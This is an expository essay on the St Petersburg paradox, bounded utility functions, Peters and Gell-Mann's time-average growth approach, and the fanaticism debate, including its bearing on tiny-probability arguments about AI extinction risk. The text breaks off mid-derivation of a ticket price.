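# Time-average evaluation of gambles and the case for bounded utility in AI-risk arguments

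## What are the St Petersburg game, bounded utility and time-average growth?

The St Petersburg game is an imaginary lottery whose average payout is infinite, although most people who played it would win only a dollar or two. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, and decision theorists still argue about it. A common response is that utility, the value a person places on outcomes, has an upper limit. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann (2014) reject a well-known argument for that limit. They think the problem arises earlier, from averaging over outcomes that no single person will experience together. The dispute matters outside gambling because a limit on utility is also a standard defence against arguments, including some about AI, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else.

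### The game and its infinite sum

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $1 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $2 if it comes on the second, $4 if it comes on the third, and in general 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars if it comes on toss n.

The *expectation* of a gamble is the sum of its possible values, after multiplying each by its probability. For this game the sum runs as follows:

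| First heads on toss | Probability | Payout | Probability × payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1 | 50 cents |
| 2 | 1/4 | $2 | 50 cents |
| 3 | 1/8 | $4 | 50 cents |
| 4 | 1/16 | $8 | 50 cents |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars | 50 cents |

Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the payout, so every row adds 50 cents. Ten rows come to $5 and a thousand rows to $500, and the rows never run out, so the sum has no limit. Someone who values gambles by their expectation should therefore pay any finite price for a ticket. But half of all players would win $1, and three quarters would win no more than $2. Real people rarely offer more than $10, according to Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*. (Some versions start the payouts at $2. Each row then adds a dollar, and the sum is just as infinite.)

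The expectation is infinite only because of the rare, very large payouts at the far end of the table. Peters gives the example of a bank that can pay out no more than about a billion dollars, which lowers the expectation to about $15. A limit like this solves the problem for any lottery a casino could actually run, but Peters finds this kind of answer unsatisfying because it doesn't settle whether expectation is the right measure.

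People used expected value to judge gambles before the St Petersburg game existed. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat were working out how to split the stakes of an unfinished game of dice, and they agreed to give each player the expectation of his winnings. Christiaan Huygens gave a simple example three years later. If a person hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other and lets you choose, the offer is worth 5 shillings. You will win either 3 or 7 shillings, and 5 is the average over many copies of you, half of whom pick each hand. Peters describes these copies as living in parallel universes, which is a fair description because they can't share their winnings with each other.

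### Utility functions, with and without a ceiling

Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli (Nicolaus's cousin) in 1738 calculated the expectation of how much each sum of money is worth to the person, instead of the expectation of the money itself. A *utility function* assigns a number for that worth to each sum. Both men chose a *concave* function, whose curve flattens as it rises, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

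Bernoulli used the logarithm of wealth as utility, so doubling your wealth always adds the same amount of utility, whether you go from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Cramer used the square root of the payout, which gives the St Petersburg game an expected utility of about 1.7. That is the square root of 2.9, so a ticket is worth about as much as $2.90 in hand, which is a much more believable price.

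Both curves flatten, but a large enough sum of money will push the square root or the logarithm past any number. A *bounded utility function*, by contrast, never exceeds some finite ceiling, however good the outcome. Cramer suggested one of these too, in a letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. He wrote that an enormous sum would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins.

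Suppose utility equals the number of dollars won, up to a ceiling of 10 million. The first 24 rows of the table still add 50 cents each, or $12 in all. Every longer run of tosses counts as 10 million, and the chance of getting one is about one in 17 million, so those rows together add only about 60 cents. The game is therefore worth about $12.60, and doubling the ceiling to 20 million adds only 50 cents. A bounded function can also level off gradually, or even rise for ever if the steps shrink fast enough. For example, the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on always increases but never passes 1.

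Logarithmic utility already gives the St Petersburg game a finite price. The usual reason for also bounding utility goes back to the mathematician Karl Menger, who argued in 1934 that payouts can be made to grow so fast that even the expected logarithm is infinite.

Bernoulli thought of utility as the worth of money to its owner. Modern decision theorists more often follow John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 built utility out of preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. If you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, you can assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. If you would be equally happy with a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

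Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind exist exactly when a person's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** someone who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, ranks C at least as high as A.
- **Continuity:** for any middling option, some mixture of a better and a worse one is exactly as attractive.
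- **Independence:** mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into two gambles does not change which of them the person prefers.

Such a person chooses as if maximising expected utility. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function therefore represents preferences over gambles, and it need not measure how good the outcomes are. Suppose someone prefers ten more happy years for certain to an even chance of twenty-five. The later years might add less to this person's life, or they might add just as much and the person dislikes risk. We can't tell which from the choice alone. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, accordingly treats utility as a hybrid of welfare and attitude to risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, is less troubled by the difference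 between utility and welfare. She suggests that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one exact scale, so theorists were free to adopt the von Neumann–Morgenstern one.

If Dietrich is right, a person's utility function can be bounded even if the value they assign to outcomes is not. They could think that a future twice as large is twice as good, but still refuse to gamble on it when the chance of getting it is very small.

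### Following one person through time

Peters keeps the payoffs in money but changes the type of average. He asks how one person does after taking many gambles in a row, rather than how many parallel copies of that person do on average. He therefore looks at the *time-average growth rate*, the rate at which wealth grows along a single path when the gamble repeats for a very long time.

The two averages can move in opposite directions, as a coin-toss example in Peters and Adamou (2026), *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, shows. Heads raises a gambler's wealth by 50%, and tails cuts it by 40%. Starting from $100, the gambler has either $150 or $60 after one toss, an average of $105. By expectation this is a good bet, and after 100 rounds the average over all parallel copies of the gambler is about $13,150.

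For a single gambler, one heads and one tails, in either order, turn $100 into $90, a compounding loss of about 5% per toss. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads and fifty tails, the gambler has about 52 cents left. The average of $13,150 is still correct, but a small number of copies with unusually many heads hold almost all of that money.

The *state variable* is the quantity whose growth we evaluate, here the gambler's wealth, and the *dynamic* is the rule by which successive gambles change it. The dynamic in the example is *multiplicative* because each toss multiplies the gambler's current wealth. Under an *additive* dynamic, each toss would add or subtract a fixed sum whatever the gambler's wealth, say plus $50 for heads and minus $40 for tails. Fifty heads and fifty tails would then turn $100 into $600, which would also be the average over parallel copies. The first toss is the same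 gamble under both dynamics, so whether a long-lived gambler should want to play depends only on the rule for repeating it.

Which rule is realistic depends on a person's circumstances. Peters and Adamou suggest that the additive rule may suit someone who lives on wages and has no savings, and the multiplicative rule someone with a lot of invested capital. Peters and Gell-Mann think the multiplicative rule usually describes wealth better, since a millionaire and a penniless person do not have equal chances of gaining $10,000. Under the multiplicative rule, wealth that reaches zero stays there. This is the simplest case of *ruin*, a state from which the process cannot recover.

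The idea of ergodicity comes from nineteenth-century physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell replaced the average behaviour of a gas over time with an average over many imagined copies of it. A quantity is *ergodic*, in the narrow sense that Peters and his co-authors use, if those two averages agree. In the additive game, the dollar change per toss is ergodic because it averages plus $5 both across the copies and for one gambler over a long time. In the multiplicative game, the dollar change is not ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of wealth is, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Peters and Adamou call a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic an *ergodicity transformation*. For an additive dynamic, this function is a straight line, which gives the ordinary expectation of money.

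Peters therefore arrives at the same logarithm as Bernoulli, but he derives it from the way gains and losses compound, whereas Bernoulli chose it to describe what money is worth to people. Peters needs the logarithm for multiplicative gambles and a straight line for additive ones, and both are unbounded. If Menger was right that only bounded functions are acceptable, Peters can use neither. This explains why two physicists took such an interest in Menger's 1934 paper.

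### The claim under test, and its bearing on AI

Gambles with tiny probabilities and huge payoffs also turn up in ethics. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one life for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would accept that it is the better choice. But a charity with one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves ten in expectation, and choosing it means letting someone die for almost no chance of saving anyone.

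Some arguments about AI risk rely on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. Then an action that lowers the probability of extinction from AI by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation, which beats almost any ordinary good deed, even if the one-in-a-billion figure is little more than a guess. An argument that puts the risk at 10% doesn't need this reasoning. A bounded utility function blocks such reasoning because, once the payoff is near the upper bound, making it larger adds almost no utility, so a small enough probability makes the prospect's expected utility negligible. As Kosonen notes, though, a very high bound can still produce verdicts that look fanatical, in which a tiny chance of something vast beats a sure and substantial good.

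People who want this defence need a reason to believe that utility has a ceiling, and the St Petersburg game has long supplied one. Peters and Gell-Mann claim that decision theory picked up several inconsistencies over its history, and that correcting them invalidates a commonly cited argument for bounded utility functions. The argument is Menger's, and they trace his mistake partly to leaving out the price of the ticket. They reject only this argument for a bound, so a person could accept their whole paper and still believe in a ceiling for some other reason.

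Peters and Gell-Mann's method does not need a utility function, but computing a time average requires specifying a dynamic, meaning how successive gambles change the quantity at stake. This is manageable for an individual's wealth, which is the case they had in mind, though they say their reasoning applies to anything that a random growth process describes well. For a gamble on AI, someone must first choose the quantity, which might be world output, population or total welfare. They must then specify whether successive gambles add to it or multiply it, and whether there will be successive gambles at all, since one possible outcome is extinction.

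## Why do very large payoffs seem to require a bounded utility function?

Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function gives the St Petersburg game a finite value because the prizes only double. Menger's version has prizes that grow fast enough to make the expected logarithmic utility infinite, and suitable prizes can be constructed in the same way for any other unbounded utility function. Many decision theorists, though not Peters, have concluded that a rational person's utility must have an upper bound.

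### Menger's faster-growing game

The argument usually runs as follows. Let U be a person's utility function, and suppose it has no ceiling. Then some sum of money has a utility of at least 2, some larger sum has a utility of at least 4, a still larger one at least 8, and so on without end. Write xₙ for a sum with utility 2ⁿ. The tosses work as in the St Petersburg game, but the prize is xₙ if the first heads comes on toss n. The expected utility is then

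1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and this sum has no limit.

For a concrete case, let utility be the base-10 logarithm of wealth, which for these round sums is the number of zeros. Suppose the player starts with $1, which has a utility of zero. The prizes then have to bring the player's wealth to these levels:

| First heads on toss | Probability | Final wealth | Utility | Probability × utility |
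|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $100 million | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $10 quadrillion | 16 | 1 |

Each level of wealth is the square of the one before, so its logarithm doubles each time, which exactly cancels the halving of the probability. In the original game the payout only doubles, so its logarithm rises by about 0.3 per toss while the probability halves, and the later rows soon add almost nothing.

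Smaller prizes are enough with Cramer's square-root utility, since payouts of $4, $16, $64 and so on have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Such prizes exist for every unbounded utility function but not for a bounded one. If utility never exceeds 1,000, for example, no prize is large enough for the tenth toss, which would require a utility of 1,024.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) mentions a simpler way around Bernoulli's answer, which is to offer prizes that may not lose value as you get more of them, such as days of life. This version matters more for ethics because many people would insist that the ten-billionth life saved is worth as much as the first, while few would insist on this for dollars.

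### What an infinite expected utility breaks

An unbounded utility function can violate continuity, one of the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose you prefer Menger's game to a sure $10,000, and prefer the $10,000 to $1. Continuity requires that some small enough chance of playing the game, with $1 otherwise, be worse than the $10,000. But any chance above zero of playing a game with infinite expected utility, even one in a trillion, also has infinite expected utility, so you would still prefer it to the $10,000. An unbounded utility function can satisfy all four conditions when they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes. The conflict arises when they must also cover gambles like Menger's.

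Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point to an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that applies even if expected utility theory doesn't rank gambles with infinite expectations. Suppose the organiser stops the game after 1,000 tosses and pays nothing if no heads has come up by then. This shorter game has an expected utility of exactly 1,000, so it is better than any sure prize with a lower utility. The full game never pays less than the shorter one, so it must be at least as good. The same reasoning works for any number of tosses, so the full game is better than every prize it could pay.

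It is strange for a gamble to be better than every one of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas contrast this property with a principle they find compelling: if one gamble is better than each possible outcome of another, then it is better than the other gamble. If A and B are separate copies of Menger's game, you would rather have an unplayed A than whatever B pays, so by this principle A is better than B. By the same reasoning, B is better than A, although the two games are identical.

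*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example showing that someone with these preferences will also pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose you hold a ticket for a game of this kind that pays slightly more than the standard one. Once you learn what you have won, you will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ticket to the standard game, since the fresh ticket is better than any actual prize. You foresee this and would rather keep the better ticket, so you pay $50 now to rule out the swap. You could have kept the same ticket for free by turning down both offers.

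The *infinite-expectation problem* is that a gamble can have infinite expected utility even when each of its outcomes has finite utility, which makes the gamble better than all of its own outcomes. A bound on utility solves this problem completely, because no gamble can then have an expected utility above the bound or be better than all of its own outcomes.

### Fanaticism needs only finite payoffs

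The infinite-expectation problem needs a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes. Anyone who doubts that such gambles exist can therefore shrug it off. Fanaticism is harder to shrug off, because a single finite prize is enough to produce it. Stated formally, it is the following view:

> For every probability p above zero and every finite good x, there is some finite good y such that a probability p of getting y, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting x for certain.

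A fanatic first fixes the probability and the sure good, and only then looks for a large enough prize. They therefore don't have to think that any particular prize, such as a galaxy full of happy people, justifies any particular risk.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 to give away. A bednet charity would certainly use the money to prevent one death from malaria. A speculative research project would almost certainly achieve nothing with it, but would have a tiny chance of bringing about a vast number of blissful lives in the far future. Suppose this chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and success would create 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ lives. A donor who counts every life equally and maximises the expected number of lives would choose the research, because it is worth two lives in expectation and the bednets are worth one. If the bednets would save a billion people, the donor would still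 choose the research if success would create 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ lives. All these expectations are finite, and the research has only two possible outcomes.

Solving the infinite-expectation problem therefore may not solve fanaticism. If we refuse to consider gambles with infinitely many outcomes, the infinite expectations disappear, but the donor's choice doesn't change. Bernoulli's logarithm doesn't remove fanaticism either. It has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can always make up for a low probability. For the player who starts with $1, a sure $100 has a utility of 2. A one-in-a-million chance is better if the prize has a utility above two million, which takes more dollars than a 1 followed by two million zeros. Nobody could pay that much, but the definition of fanaticism requires only that such a number exists.

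The two problems are connected in the other direction. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic who accepts gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes faces the infinite-expectation problem, or something very like it, even without using expected utility. For any good x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a good x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure, then a good x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. A gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and in general xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is at least as good as the 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, and so better than x₁. By the same reasoning, it is better than x₂, x₃ and every other prize it could pay.

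### The devil's 50,000 offers

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show why fanaticism is hard to reject, despite its troubles. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², then a thousand with probability 0.999³, and so on.

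| Swaps accepted | Happy years | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the years of life on offer by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by a tenth of one per cent. But if you take every swap, you will almost certainly die that night.

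The story generalises to any good that comes in unlimited amounts. Suppose that a big enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. Then for any sure prize, there is a better gamble that offers a larger prize with a slightly lower probability. We can repeat this step, and a finite number of repetitions brings the probability below any positive level. If betterness is *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, the final long shot is better than the sure prize. This conclusion is known as fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call *recklessness*.

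There are two ways to block this chain. You can deny that betterness is transitive, an option they leave to others. Or you can accept what they call *timidity*, the view that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Every theory of how to value gambles is therefore reckless, timid or non-transitive.

For someone who maximises expected utility, being reckless means having an unbounded utility function, and being timid means having a bounded one. Suppose that the utility of y happy years is y/(y + 100). A hundred years then has a utility of 0.5 and 900 years a utility of 0.9. You will accept the devil's first five offers, which bring you to 100,000 years, with a utility of 0.999001. A sixth swap would multiply the probability by 0.999, and because utility never exceeds 1, no number of years could make up for that. You will refuse a million years, and you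 would refuse 10^50,000 years at the same probability.

Beckstead and Thomas have another argument that makes timidity harder to accept, even if stopping after five swaps may seem sensible. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change the machinery so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of winning cases it malfunctions and saves 999. This looks like a clear improvement. The next change raises the usual number saved to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. After a thousand such changes, a winning ticket usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and a malfunction saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, then a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who is timid about this case has to reject at least one of the thousand changes, even though each one multiplies the usual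 number saved by ten and risks saving only one fewer life.

Timidity is also awkward in practice. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper notes that it makes some decisions depend on extremely small differences in probability. A decision-maker would sometimes need more precise probability estimates than anyone has to know which option is best.

### Lives on a distant planet

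Some arguments for fanaticism rely on people whom nobody's choices can affect. The version below follows *Tiny probabilities of great value*, using small numbers that are easy to check. You can either create one happy life for certain (Safe) or take a 28% chance of creating four (Risky). Whatever you choose, between zero and three happy people will live on a distant planet.

| Probability | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
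|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the last two rows, the total is always between one and four lives. Safe assigns the 28% probability to a total of one, while Risky assigns it to a total of four. Risky therefore has a better chance of saving at least two, three, or four lives. This means Risky *stochastically dominates* Safe, which is to say that it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Nearly all decision theorists agree that we should prefer a dominant option.

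But the people on the distant planet have nothing to do with your choice. If you accept *separability*, the principle that you may ignore them, then Risky must also be better than Safe on its own. A gamble with a 28% chance is hardly fanatical, but the same argument works however small the chance is. If the distant population could be any number from zero to a million, with each number from one upwards having a probability of just under one in a million, the argument favours a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives over one life for certain.

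Wilkinson gives a related argument about learning. Suppose you reject fanaticism and would choose Safe if you knew how many people lived on the planet, whatever the number was. While you don't know the number, dominance favours Risky. You would then choose Risky even though you already know that you would switch to Safe once you learned the number.

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them lead to contradictions. To test separability, he compares a St Petersburg game W, which produces 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, with two games X and Y, which have the same probabilities but produce one life fewer in each outcome (1, 3, 7 and so on). W dominates both X and Y, so by separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there.

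Russell then links the games with one extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X yields one life and Y yields one life fewer than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, they swap. Each still has a 1/2 chance of yielding one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. But together they always yield exactly twice W's prize, as do two copies of W. Separability and dominance therefore imply that one package is better than another that yields exactly the same number of lives in every case.

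A version of the St Petersburg game that always pays one extra life dominates the ordinary game. But once a fanatic learns what the improved version has paid, they would rather have an unplayed ordinary game, whatever the result. Under the learning principle, foreseeable changes of mind should guide us, so the improved version isn't better. A fanatic therefore has to give up either dominance or the learning principle, and can't use both to argue for fanaticism.

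These contradictions all require gambles with infinitely many outcomes, so a defender of fanaticism can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many, and the argument about the distant planet still works. Russell asks what would justify this restriction, since the reason for ignoring distant people seems to have nothing to do with how many outcomes a gamble has. *Tiny probabilities of great value* mentions another possibility from Wilkinson's later work, which is to ignore distant events only when they are statistically independent of your own gamble. This weaker principle doesn't apply to Russell's linked coins, is consistent with dominance, and still supports fanaticism. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent view on offer is very strange.

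### What a ceiling costs

A bounded utility function has drawbacks even when the probabilities are not small. Suppose that ten billion happy years bring you very close to the upper bound on utility, and consider two bets on a fair coin from Beckstead and Thomas. If it lands heads, the first bet gives you 10¹⁰ happy years and the second gives you 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, you suffer for an hour with the first bet and for an hour and one second with the second. Multiplying the happy years by 10⁷⁰ can then add less utility than the extra second of suffering removes, in which case you should take the first bet.

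A bound also makes choices depend on things they can't affect. Suppose the utility of a world with N good lives is N/(N + 10 billion), and compare a sure billion extra lives with a 1% chance of 200 billion. In an otherwise empty universe, the sure option adds 0.09 to utility and the gamble adds less than 0.01, so the sure option is much better. Now suppose ten trillion people already live in a galaxy we will never reach. Both options add far less utility than before, but the gamble now adds about twice as much as the sure option, so the ranking reverses.

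Uncertainty about the past can have similar effects. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that earlier centuries were wonderful too. If the historians are right, total utility is already close to its upper bound, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If some far-fetched conspiracy theory is true and the past was in fact horrible, utility is further from the bound and each benefit adds more. Someone with a bounded utility function might therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. Boundedness is meant to keep far-fetched possibilities from dominating our decisions, but in this case it gives one of them more influence.

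Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, thinks that distant lives can reasonably matter. In his example, a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build one of two spacecraft to let a few people escape. The first works only if one theory of physics is true, and the second only if an equally likely rival theory is true. If the first theory is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, but if the second is true, we are probably alone. Tarsney would build the second spacecraft, because it protects against a universe that is empty for ever. Anyone who agrees with him cares about the total, and can't object to bounded utility merely because distant lives affect how it ranks options. The reversal in the galaxy example is still hard to like, because nothing comparable to an empty universe is at stake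 there.

Kosonen proves a more damaging result. If the value of a world is the sum of the value in each person's life, a decision-maker who maximises a bounded utility function of that total will sometimes choose a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some people.

A decision-maker with a bounded utility function can choose a lottery that is worse for everybody, as an example with two people shows. In the first lottery, a fair coin gives both people 100 happy years if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. In the second, heads gives one person 99 years and the other none, and tails does the reverse. Both people would choose the first lottery for themselves, because it offers the same chance of a prize that is a year longer. But the total is either 200 or 0 years in the first lottery and always 99 in the second. If a total of T years has a utility of T/(T + 100), the first lottery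 has an expected utility of about 0.33 and the second about 0.50, so the decision-maker picks the second. This happens because the utility curve flattens, which makes a steady total attractive, and any function that rises towards a ceiling has to flatten somewhere.

It is also doubtful that a ceiling on utility stops tiny probabilities from dominating in the cases people worry about most. Tarsney points out that we rarely choose between a certainty and a long shot. More often, a very good future already has a decent chance, and we choose between raising that chance slightly and doing some definite good. The definite good would then most likely occur in a world already near the ceiling, where it adds little utility.

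Take the function N/(N + 10 billion) again, and suppose there will be 10 billion lives if humanity dies out soon and 10¹⁶ if it doesn't, with a 1% chance of dying out. Adding one good life for certain increases expected utility by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, nearly all of it from the unlikely case in which humanity dies out. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion increases it by 5 × 10⁻¹³, twice as much. If utility were simply the number of lives, with no bound, a cut of one in 10¹⁶ would match the extra life. The bound raises that threshold about 5,000-fold, but most people who find the result without a bound fanatical will probably find this one fanatical too.

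Some philosophers also doubt that rationality can require a bounded utility function. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that it seems rational to value each extra happy day as much as the last and to take risks accordingly, which makes a utility function unbounded. He also raises a problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right and weigh the theories by their probabilities. If they give any credence to a theory on which value is unbounded, its stakes can be high enough to outweigh all the others, so a bound protects only people who are certain that value is bounded.

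### Other ways to escape fanaticism

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. The simple form of this rule fails because we can divide almost any event into many unlikely ones. For example, each ticket in a fair lottery with a billion tickets has a negligible chance of winning, but one of them will win. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a more careful rule, *tail discounting*, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each gamble, up to some fixed total probability, except to break ties.

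This avoids the problem with the lottery but makes the result depend heavily on the cut-off. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a prize counts in full when its probability is just above that and hardly counts when it is just below. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is below the threshold and the chance of creating one life is above it, the first is no better than the second, however close the two probabilities are. The rule also gives no protection from long shots to someone whose chance of success is slightly above the threshold.

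Tarsney proposes that we must never choose a stochastically dominated option, and otherwise may choose as we like. Considered alone, a long shot doesn't dominate a sure thing, so this rule would let us choose either. But we are always uncertain about how much value there is elsewhere in the universe, and adding this uncertainty to both options can make the one with the higher expected value dominant. The distant planet was a contrived example, because its population depended on the same event as the gamble, but Tarsney proves that the effect is general when the background uncertainty is large enough and extreme totals are not too improbable.

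The effect disappears for very small probabilities, which may let us avoid fanaticism. Under Tarsney's assumptions, a long shot with a big enough prize dominates a sure thing only if its probability is greater than roughly the sure payoff divided by the spread of the background uncertainty (the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles). If the sure thing saves one life and the spread is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a billion. We have to take the long shot if its probability is above the threshold, but we can refuse it if the probability is lower, however large the prize. Tarsney thinks that donations to reduce the risk of human extinction may well be above the threshold. Wearing full protective equipment to work every day, in case you are carrying a germ that could end humanity, is probably below it.

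In his recent book, Tarsney combines this with a wider *permissive* view, on which rationality allows a range of attitudes to long shots and forbids only the extremes. He rules out full fanaticism because fanatics can end up with less than they could have had for certain, like the ticket holder who paid $50 for nothing. He also rules out a blanket refusal to trade sure benefits for small shifts in probability, because it leads to circular preferences.

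A person who always accepts a one-in-a-million risk of loss in exchange for a sure benefit can go in a circle. Suppose they have a lottery with a million equally likely results, and they are offered one more life in every result in exchange for a million fewer lives in the first. They accept, then accept the same offer for the second result, and so on through the list. After a million offers, every result has gained a million lives and lost a million lives, so the person has the lottery they started with, even though they saw each trade as an improvement.

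On the permissive view, people with bounded utility functions are rational, and so are people who have no settled preference about some long shots. Because this view makes a bound optional, it gives no grounds for calling people without one mistaken, or for setting the bound at any particular level.

Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism than accept the consequences of denying it. Staking everything on one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ sounds absurd, though Beckstead and Thomas concede that our intuitions may be unreliable here, because nobody can picture 10¹⁰⁰ lives and anyone who offered such a bet in real life would probably be lying. But they also think that people who are fanatical about finite payoffs will have trouble avoiding fanaticism about infinite ones. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite number of happy years is better than a century for certain, then the same chance of living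 happily for ever must be better still. The same reasoning applies to every nonzero probability and every finite good, so a fanatic has to prefer any nonzero chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, even a huge and certain one.

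## How does a time average put a finite price on the St Petersburg game?

Rare, enormous payouts raise the growth rate of a single player's wealth over time far less than they raise the expected value, so time averaging gives a St Petersburg ticket a price of only a few dollars for most players. Rare, large gains also raise the growth rate less than the expected value in the simpler coin toss described earlier, which multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails.

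### Why the average grows while most gamblers lose

A gambler who starts with $100 and plays two rounds ends up with $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, a rise of 5% a round. But three of the four results are losses, and the $225 result accounts for just over half of the total.

The money becomes more concentrated with every round. After 100 rounds, a gambler needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, and only about 14% of the parallel copies have that many. About 1% have 62 or more, enough to beat the average of $13,150, and they hold about 98% of all the money. Copies with at least 71 heads, about one in 62,000, hold more than half of it.

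Peters's *The infamous coin toss* includes a simulation in which readers can watch the time average and the ensemble average diverge. Gamblers could get the ensemble average by sharing their money, but Peters and Gell-Mann note that the group would have to grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

### From repeated multiplication to a logarithm

Suppose the first round multiplies wealth by r₁, the second by r₂, and so on. After T rounds, the gambler's wealth is

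W(T) = W(0) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

To find the growth per round, we look for the constant factor that would have led to the same final wealth. This is the T-th root of the product r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T. If k of the T tosses were heads, the root equals

1.5^(k/T) × 0.6^(1 − k/T)

As T grows, the share of heads k/T approaches 1/2 with probability one. The root therefore approaches √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5.1% a round. Individual luck no longer affects the result in the long run, because nearly every gambler gets the same proportion of heads.

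Peters uses the same steps for any gamble. If outcome n has probability pₙ and multiplies wealth by rₙ, the long-run factor per round is r₁ to the power p₁, times r₂ to the power p₂, and so on. Taking the natural logarithm turns this product into a sum:

g = p₁ ln r₁ + p₂ ln r₂ + p₃ ln r₃ + …

This is the time-average growth rate, and the *log criterion* is to choose the gamble that maximizes it. For the coin, g is half of ln 1.5 plus half of ln 0.6, or about −0.053. To find the growth rate of the expectation, we first average the two factors to get 1.05, then take the logarithm to get about +0.049.

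g describes a long stretch of time, even though its formula is an expectation over the outcomes of a single round. Peters explains this by cutting one round into many short slices. With 1,000 slices, 500 multiply wealth by the thousandth root of 1.5 and the other 500 by the thousandth root of 0.6. Wealth then ends the round at 0.949 times its starting level, the same factor per round as the average over a very long game. For this to work, each outcome must occur with the right frequency and act on the wealth left by the others.

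The derivation needs three assumptions. The rounds must be independent, or the share of heads might not settle at one half. The gambler must reinvest gains and bear losses, or the factors would not multiply. The gambler must also keep being offered equivalent gambles, which is easy to accept for the coin but harder for the St Petersburg game.

### The price of a ticket

Suppose a player with w dollars pays c dollars for a ticket. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player ends up with w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars. The growth rate is therefore

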